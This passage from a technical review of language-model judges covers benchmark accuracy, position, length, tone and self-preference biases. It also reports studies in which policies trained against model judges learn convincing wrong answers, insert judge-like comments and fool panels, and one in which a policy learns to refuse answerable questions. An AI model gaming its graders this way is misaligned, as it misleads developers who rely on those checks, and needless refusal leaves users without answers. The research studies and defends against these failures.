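The JudgeBench scores rest on only about 150 pairs, so small differences between judges may be due to chance. Problems with the labels also limit how much further the scores can rise. Land and Bikel flagged questions on which stronger models disagree with the official label more often than weaker models do. These made up 14% of JudgeBench's knowledge questions and 3% to 7% of the questions in its other subjects. Across all the benchmarks they studied, a reference model classed about four-fifths of the flagged questions as mislabelled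 or as having no single best answer.

In its original form, *RewardBench 2* (2025) asks the judge to find one good answer among four, which is harder than choosing between two. If a judge orders 94% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it will place the good answer above all three others 0.94³ = 83% of the time. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, ran this version with the models' reasoning mode switched off. Each judge scored every answer from 1 to 10, either once or eight times with the scores averaged:

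| Domain | GPT-5.4, one score | GPT-5.4, average of eight | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one score | Claude Sonnet 4.6, average of eight | Labels flagged by Land and Bikel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 87.3% | 92.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 7% |
| Factuality | 76.4% | 86.7% | 71.6% | 84.7% | 10% |
| Staying on topic | 70.1% | 81.8% | 72.1% | 83.2% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 61.2% | 74.9% | 75.3% | 89.0% | 9% |
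| Precise instructions | 34.0% | 44.7% | 38.1% | 52.9% | 21% |
| All five | 71.7% | 81.5% | 72.3% | 82.7% | – |

Both judges did worst on precise instructions, such as formatting requirements, where a program checks which answer complies. Some of those failures may reflect flaws in the benchmark. Land and Bikel describe cases in which the official winner follows the letter of an instruction but a rejected answer serves its purpose better. For factuality, two language models supplied the labels and the benchmark kept only the cases on which they agreed, so a judge that makes the same factual errors as those models would score well.

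Judging a long task is harder than judging a single answer. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on records of agents using computers and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful and failed attempts. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the record, reached 80.9%. Without the tools it reached 68.6%, but Qwen3.6-27B did better without tools (77.6%) than with them (70.4%). *OSReward* (2026), another test of such judges, found that every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete.

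### Taste and error detection

Kimi-K3 scored highest of the 21 judges on JudgeBench. Gemma-3-27B scored 27 points lower, but it agreed with people slightly more often than Kimi-K3 did on MT-Bench and Arena-Expert. How often a judge agrees with people therefore seems to be a poor measure of whether it can spot mistakes.

People's votes depend partly on their priorities. Cao and colleagues asked each judge to compare answers on 87 separate qualities, such as detail, clarity and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. In one example, all 19 judges found the same home workout plan more specific than the other, but they split 8 to 11 over which plan was better because they differed over how much specificity should count.

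However, when judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, so on correctness they often disagreed about the answers themselves.

The researchers then fitted the weight of each quality to each dataset's own labels. This raised average agreement with the MT-Bench votes from 62.1% to 78.5%, but lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 73.2% to 70.9%. New weights can bring a judge's ratings closer to people's, but they can't make up for mistakes the judge didn't detect. The gain on MT-Bench also helps explain why many 2026 judges fall short of GPT-4's 2023 result there, though the two studies used different procedures and their figures aren't directly comparable.

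### Random and systematic errors

Repeating a verdict and averaging the results reduces a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. In Lail and Markham's results, averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by almost ten points, mostly by breaking ties, and did little to correct firm mistakes. The benchmark counts a tie for first place as a wrong answer, and whole-number scores often tie. Ties occurred on 20.4% of questions with one score and on 4.5% with the average of eight. Subtracting ties from the errors shows that the judge preferred a wrong answer outright on about 8% of questions with one score and 14% with eight. Accuracy still rose because more of the broken ties went to right answers than to wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the first three scores.

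To measure a systematic error, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change. They also need to know how many would have changed anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice and calculate

$$\text{excess} = \text{share of verdicts changed by the cue} - \text{share changed by plain repetition}$$

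If a fake citation changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the excess is 8 percentage points. The study counts this excess as a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points.

The result also depends on which answer contains the cue. If a judge penalizes padding, adding it to the worse answer will not lower the judge's measured accuracy, because the judge will choose the better answer even more often. Lukassen and colleagues therefore pad the better answer in a separate test.

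### Order

If a judge picks the same position after two answers are swapped, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, because the order doesn't change which answer is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to summaries of 200 science news articles. The study kept the summaries almost the same length, which left little difference in quality between them, and made each judge pick a winner. Judges chose the same position in both orders on 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

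Those figures alone don't prove a bias, because a judge that tossed a coin would choose the same position twice on half of all pairs. But such a judge would favour the two positions equally, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not. When the article came before the summaries, it was about 52 times as likely to choose the first summary twice as to choose the second twice. When the article came last, it favoured the second summary instead, by a factor of 3.6. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The same judge can therefore appear to favour the first answer or the last, depending on how a developer arranges the prompt.

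Position bias varies widely even among newer judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the pairs of summaries for which swapping the order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose the second summary both times on 794 of them and the first summary both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for one position.

Lukassen and colleagues found that five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. These judges are newer than those of Zarei and colleagues, but their task was also easier, because one answer in each pair was better by design. The results therefore don't show how the new judges would treat nearly equal answers, which are common when one policy writes both.

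### Length

Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of the summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had each model rewrite its summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

The drop of 17 points is an upper estimate of the bias, because a longer summary can include another fact, which a judge should reward. A cleaner test adds words without adding content. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models wrong answers (184 words on average) and correct answers (171 words) to school arithmetic problems. They then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A model that judged only correctness would choose the correct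 answer equally often at either length.

None of the five did. An older model chose the correct answer more often after the expansion, but several newer ones chose it less often. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. These were reward models, and the size of the effect may not be the same for prompted judges. Still, a developer who assumes every judge favors long answers may adjust for length in the wrong direction.

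### Style and familiarity

In the hardest style comparison in the RM-Bench benchmark, a judge must choose between a plain answer and a worse one with more detail and formatting. In Cao and colleagues' study, Kimi-K3 chose the plain answer 83.6% of the time, Gemma-3-27B 46.9%, and Mistral-Small-24B 29.7%. A score below 50% means presentation usually outweighed the difference in quality.

Some of those choices may be defensible. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the labels in the chat part of this comparison, because a very short answer can be less useful than a detailed one with a small flaw. They flagged only 3% in mathematics and 12% in code, so faulty labels are unlikely to explain most of the failures there.

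Tone can matter even more. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. Most are fine-tuned language models, and they cost far less to run than ordinary judges. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Several also favored an answer when told that most people preferred it. The 2026 language-model judges were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

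Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Wrong answers also scored higher without the phrase than with it.

A judge may also favour text that resembles what it would have written. The usual measure is perplexity, which for an answer of $L$ tokens is

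$$\text{perplexity}(y\mid x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges with human ones and found that the models rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. Perplexity is lower when the judge gives the answer's tokens higher probabilities. It is 2 if every token has a probability of 50%, and 10 if every token has a probability of 10%. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar text can look like a preference for its own answers.

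### Do judges favour their own answers?

The best-known study of whether model judges favour their own writing is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). When asked to pick out its own summaries of news articles, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned models to recognise their own text, and found that the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. This suggested that recognition might cause the preference.

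A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or it may simply write better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations using mathematics, factual questions and code, where external checks show which answer is correct. A model's preference for its own answer is deserved when that answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful when the reverse is true. Larger models favoured themselves more, and much of that preference was deserved, but they still tended to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

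Total votes can hide the harmful part. Suppose a judge's own answer is better on a share $a$ of the questions. The judge votes for itself at rate $d$ when it deserves to win and at rate $u$ when it doesn't. The difference between its share of votes and its share of deserved wins is

$$(1-a)\,u-a\,(1-d)$$

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's, and its own answer is better on 80 of 100 questions ($a=0.8$). If it votes for itself on 90% of those 80 ($d=0.9$) and on half of the other 20 ($u=0.5$), it votes for itself 82 times. That total is only two too high because the judge's errors mostly cancel: it votes for ten of its own worse answers and against eight of its better ones. Researchers therefore concentrate on $u$, the rate at which the judge votes for itself when its answer is worse.

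### Comparing a judge's mistakes with another model's

Even $u$ mixes two things. A judge that answered a question wrongly may not know enough to judge it, and may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a better answer from a reference model.
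2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer, averaged over both orders.
3. Replace that answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference answer, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

Self-preference is only the difference between how a judge rates its own wrong answers and how it rates another model's wrong answers. If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 40% chance of being better and gives another model's wrong answer 38%, self-preference accounts for 2 points. The other 38 points come from poor judgement unrelated to authorship.

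Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. They found that the judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. In half the experiments, the remaining bias was not statistically significant, and in 44% it was zero or negative. Some reductions in measured self-preference exceed 100% because the judge was harsher on its own wrong answers than on other models'. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

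Models differ widely around the average. Each cell below gives the judge's average vote for its own wrong answer, with the excess in points in brackets. Bold marks a statistically significant excess. MBPP+ is a set of short programming tasks.

| Judge | MATH-500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% (−1.5) | 53.9% (**2.8**) | 50.1% (−0.4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% (**12.4**) | 67.6% (**17.1**) | 15.3% (0.5) |
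| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% (**20.0**) | 62.0% (**19.3**) | 25.8% (**10.3**) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% (−4.7) | 35.5% (0.3) | 29.6% (**1.0**) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% (−2.1) | 46.8% (**7.3**) | 37.8% (**6.5**) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% (−3.8) | 65.4% (**23.3**) | 38.7% (**9.0**) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% (1.4) | 43.2% (0.9) | 41.0% (**8.4**) |

The largest Qwen model still had a significant excess on all three tests, and both 70-billion-parameter Llama models had one on two. These results are based on few questions because strong models make few mistakes. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, gave only 20 wrong answers on MATH-500 and 50 on MMLU.

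On news summaries, the control reversed the original finding. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior summaries, by 18 points on one set of articles and 23 on the other. But the other summaries came from newer or larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. Those models' summaries may have been inferior by a smaller margin than GPT-4's, which would make GPT-4 look harsher on its own summaries than it was.

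The same difficulty could inflate the excess elsewhere, because a large model's wrong answer may be better argued than the one that replaces it. Roytburg and colleagues tried using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge and, separately, only replacements from models of similar accuracy. Both gave similar results, with wider margins of error. They also asked judges to reason before voting, which *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had recommended as a remedy. The effect was inconsistent, and on MATH-500 two Qwen models had a larger excess with reasoning than without it.

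There is little evidence on whether newer models favour their own output. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b both to write summaries and to judge them, and found that it showed no overall preference for its own summaries when compared with the other judges. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) had three models grade the same agents on tasks that require software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked its successor, Opus 4.7, fifth, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked it second. This is evidence against judges favouring their developer's other models, but it doesn't test whether a judge favours its own answers.

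### Why uncertainty still matters for training

In self-rewarding training, the same policy usually writes both answers in a preference pair. If its judge added a fixed bonus to everything the policy wrote, both scores would rise equally and the preferred answer would stay the same. The bonus would matter if it led a yes-or-no judge to accept more wrong answers, or if the judge compared answers from several models.

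Uncertainty does not cancel in this way. After the correction, Llama-3.1-8B showed no self-preference on MATH-500, yet on questions it had answered wrongly, it assigned an average probability of 33% to its own wrong answer being better than a correct one. If its votes follow those probabilities, its pairwise accuracy on such questions is about 67%. By the earlier formula, $2q-1$, it would supply only about a third of the training signal that true labels would on these questions, from which it has the most to learn.

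An uncertain judge's errors are not necessarily random. Zarei and colleagues think their judges relied on position because the summaries gave them little else to judge by. Similarly, most of the cues Lukassen and colleagues tested on typed decision models mainly changed verdicts that were already uncertain. When a judge cannot tell which answer is correct, its choice may depend on length, tone or familiar wording, and training can then reinforce whichever of these the judge favours.

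## Training that rewards convincing wrong answers

A judge's error rates depend on the mix of answers it grades, and training changes that mix, so rates measured beforehand may no longer apply. Suppose 95% of a policy's wrong answers contain an obvious slip, and the judge accepts 5% of these. The other 5% read well, and the judge accepts 95% of them. Its false-positive rate is 9.5%. Training rewards the wrong answers that read well, so the policy writes more of them. If they grow to 80% of its wrong answers, the false-positive rate rises to 77%, even though the judge would still grade any given answer the same way.

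Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this shift on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Small Qwen2.5 policies wrote out their solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for the approval of a frozen, reference-free judge. The threshold for approval was set so that each judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. These are the results for five judges and a policy with half a billion parameters, whose accuracy began at 33%:

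| Judge | Pairwise accuracy at the start | False-positive rate at the start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.9% | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4% | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |

The judge with the highest starting accuracy held up best, but its false-positive rate still almost tripled. That judge accepted one solution in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

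The half-billion-parameter policy's failure to improve under a judge proves little, because rewarding it for correct answers didn't clearly raise its accuracy either. The larger policy is more informative because it gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers but made no clear gain under any of five judges.

Raising a judge's measured accuracy can make it easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to judge answers by comparing them with a known solution, which is much easier than judging without one. Among answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy was earning rewards for a lone opening bracket or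 a string of gibberish, and the policy's accuracy then collapsed. Without fine-tuning, the same model did not break down as a judge during this training.

### Rising approval, flat accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and ran for two rounds:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions. It must return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format, with its reasoning mode switched off.
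2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the solution. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. An accepted answer and a rejected answer to the same question form a preference pair, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

A program also compared each final answer with the one in the dataset. Neither the policy nor the judge had access to this check, and training never used it.

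On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer, five-round runs on a smaller set of questions, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

The judge had looked useful at the start. It accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, so by the filtering formula, 28% of accepted answers should have been correct. Part of this apparent skill may have come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. When a policy can't solve a problem, it can raise its score only by writing a wrong answer that the judge is more likely to accept.

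### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, and let the false-negative rate (FNR) be the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts the remaining correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

$$\text{pass}=a\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

$$\text{pass}-a=(1-a)\,\text{FPR}-a\,\text{FNR}$$

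Wrongly accepted answers widen the gap and wrongly rejected answers narrow it, so a judge that makes many mistakes of both kinds can still have a gap of zero.

The formula fits Zhou's figures. Before training, $0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036=0.507$, which equals 0.716 minus 0.209. Zhou reports the rates after training for the least affected of the three runs, in which the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of correct ones. With accuracy at 0.202, this gives a gap of about 0.716. The average gap over all three runs was 0.735.

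The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer. FPR is then 1, FNR is 0, and the gap is $1-a$. Zhou calls this ceiling a falsifiable bound, but if accuracy is measured at the same time as the pass rate, the bound says only that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. It becomes a prediction when $a$ is the accuracy before training, because it then assumes that training won't make the policy less accurate. How close the gap comes to the ceiling is more informative:

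| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems), full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

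The headline gap of 73.5 points therefore depends on a policy that Zhou deliberately weakened. In a single run with full reasoning, the gap was only 8.6 points, mainly because the policy made fewer mistakes. The judge still accepted more than half of the remaining mistakes. On TruthfulQA, the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

### Finding the cause

When a model grades itself, a higher pass rate could mean that the judge has become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, the frozen judge accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the policy had learned to make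 its mistakes more convincing to the judge. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

The training algorithm did not cause the problem either. Training with the same algorithm and data, but with pairs chosen by exact match to the true answer, raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap by less than one point.

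Selecting answers without any training had a similar effect. Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the program it chose from 16. Choosing from 16 raised the share of programs that passed hidden unit tests only from 27% to 29%, a generation-verification gap of 2 points. When a Llama judge chose from the same programs, its pass rate was 11 points below the true pass rate under a strict instruction and 72 points above it under a lenient one.

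The result partly held for a second model family. Zhou repeated the self-training five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted increased. Self-training can therefore avoid this failure, at least over two rounds, but developers would need an external check to know whether a given run had avoided it.

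### Why a panel of judges can fail together

Judges from other model families might catch errors that a model misses in its own work. Zhou had several judges grade answers that the 4-billion-parameter policy gave before and after training. The panel in the last row combines the first three judges and accepts an answer only if all three accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | TPR − FPR, before | TPR − FPR, after |
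|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

These figures also come from the least affected run. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

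If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 65.1% × 48.0% × 76.4% = 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after it. It actually accepted 44% and 55%. Shared errors therefore had most of their effect before training, when they nearly doubled the panel's false-positive rate. Training then raised all three judges' individual false-positive rates, so the panel would have accepted almost half of the wrong answers even if the errors had been independent.

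Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest, or 50% overall. Three independent judges would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these judges do so 36.5% of the time, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. A majority vote accepts 50%, the same as a single judge. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, a panel that must be unanimous accepts 73% of them. A majority vote accepts 97%, which is worse than a single judge's 90%.

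Zhou proves a general version of this. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, so is a panel of those judges under any voting rule in which an extra vote for an answer never counts against it. The proof doesn't cover a judge that rejects plausible answers for reasons such as having calculated a different result.

Training against the panel did not change accuracy, but it led judges to accept more wrong answers. The panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

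Two other studies found shared errors in judges that no policy had been trained to fool. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

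$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

At that correlation, adding more judges could never make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the nine judges were also worth only about two votes on RewardBench's answer pairs.

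Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in true claims and showed them to three small models from different families. When a number was wrong, all three models accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When a name was wrong, they did so 18 times as often. When given a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim.

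### Committing to an answer first

The remedy in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* requires the judge to write down its own final answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two match. A judge told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The same model accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. The test covered 128 questions and about 90 wrong answers, so the judge accepted roughly 64 wrong answers under the first method and one under the second.

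The model solves 93% of the problems when it works alone, so by the earlier bound, a judge that solved them independently would have a false-positive rate of at most about 7%. The 71.9% rate therefore means that either the policy's answer influenced the judge's calculation or the judge never did a proper one.

Zhou favours the first explanation and calls the effect anchoring. The amount of reasoning allowed may also matter, since the model is right about 20% of the time without written reasoning and 93% of the time when it solves the problems as a judge. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that scored the policy's answers could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems itself could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on.

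Hiding the policy's answer until the judge has finished works equally well. On the full test set, this judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after the policy's training. When Zhou then used its verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the policy's arithmetic accuracy stayed roughly flat.

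It also needs a final answer that a program can match, which essays and advice don't have. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but has not tried this.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge that compares answers with its own is only as good as its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, express this as a formula for questions with a single correct answer. If the judge solves a share $c$ of the questions, and a wrong answer matches the judge's own answer with probability $\rho$, then

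$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\tfrac12\,(1+c-\rho)$$

Suppose a judge solves 40% of a set of four-option questions. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, $\rho$ is 0.2 and its pairwise accuracy is 60%. If the judge and the policy tend to choose the same wrong options, $\rho$ might be 0.4, and pairwise accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance.

Training can raise $\rho$, because copying the judge's mistakes earns full reward. Suppose a judge solves 93 of 100 problems and a policy learns to reproduce all its answers. The policy gets 93 right, and the judge accepts all seven of its mistakes. The false-positive rate is 100%, but the gap between pass rate and accuracy is only 7 points. The judge's error rate limits this gap, but the policy can still earn full reward for wrong answers on every problem the judge gets wrong.

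Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found an example of this in code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in rounds of eight, and the two that scored best in each round became the models for the next. Half the score came from unit tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the programs really worked. The table counts programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests, in two runs of each kind:

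| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Read a length of time from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the faulty programs also merged ranges that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. Making the judge commit to its own program first solved the problem because that program was correct. In the second task, the judge's program accepted badly formed text, and selection favoured programs with the same fault.

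A simple test would have predicted the second failure. Gozel asked the judge to solve the time-reading task three times, and it failed each time. The judge's size was a poor predictor, because a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the range task more reliably than Opus and approved only 4 faulty programs as an ordinary judge. In Zhou's programming experiment, however, the larger judges benefited more from committing first, which cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

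Gozel tested only four small tasks, two of which were too easy to produce any failures. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges. The study included a review of 24 judge prompts that come with popular evaluation software. None required the judge to commit to its own answer first, and nine instructed it to work through the problem while it could already see the answer it was judging, which is close to the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

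### Larger models with full reasoning

This kind of reward hacking can also occur when the model's reasoning isn't suppressed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with full reasoning on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model as a frozen judge. Without debate, the trained model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from about 66% to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy to 77.3%.

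The policy learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reward hacking emerged faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one.

This policy, unlike Zhou's, improved before it got worse, so stopping training at the right moment would have preserved a real gain in accuracy. But developers can't tell when accuracy peaks unless they have known answers to check against.

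Judges that reason before giving a verdict may provide more reliable rewards outside mathematics. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares policies using scores from a stronger judge that was not used to train them. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually scored worse with the stronger judge, while those trained with reasoning judges scored very highly. But Wang notes that these high scores came partly from adversarial outputs, so the policies may have learned to fool the stronger judge as well.

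### Which errors spread to new questions

Some mistakes that a judge rewards do not affect how the policy answers new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer was meant to earn 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. On the training questions, the judge that had trained a policy accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the policies had mostly memorised individual answers.

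Zhou's policy, by contrast, wrote convincing mistakes on questions it had never seen. The format of the answers may explain the difference, since a policy can reuse a persuasive way of setting out its working, but a wrong name is no use on another question. Consistent with this, when Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

A policy can also learn to refuse a whole category of questions when the judge rejects correct answers in that category. In one case, a judge strict enough to teach caution rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. On questions absent from training, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had been able to name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital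 for 94% of those it had refused.

To confirm the cause, the researchers took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only the 12 about former capitals. Refusals rose from 5% when all 12 answers were accepted to 90% when all were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because most of them were also unsure of those answers, and the policies trained on it refused 85% to 95% of the questions about former capitals. Overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal. Comparing pass rate with accuracy could also miss the problem, since wrongly rejected answers narrow the gap between them.

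## Biases that grow from round to round

A judge's small biases can distort a policy over several rounds of training, even if the judge never changes and every answer it accepts is correct. If the judge scores answers slightly higher when they use bold text or agree with the user, training makes the policy do both a little more, and the next round starts from those answers. After several rounds, a bias too weak to notice in a single judgment can affect the style or content of most answers.

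### How a small preference compounds

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, the result from which DPO starts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to work out when a trait spreads. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a prompt have the trait before training and a share $p'$ have it afterwards. Their result is equivalent to

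$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ among answers with the trait, and $m_0$ is the same average among the rest. The trait spreads if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, whether or not it makes answers better.

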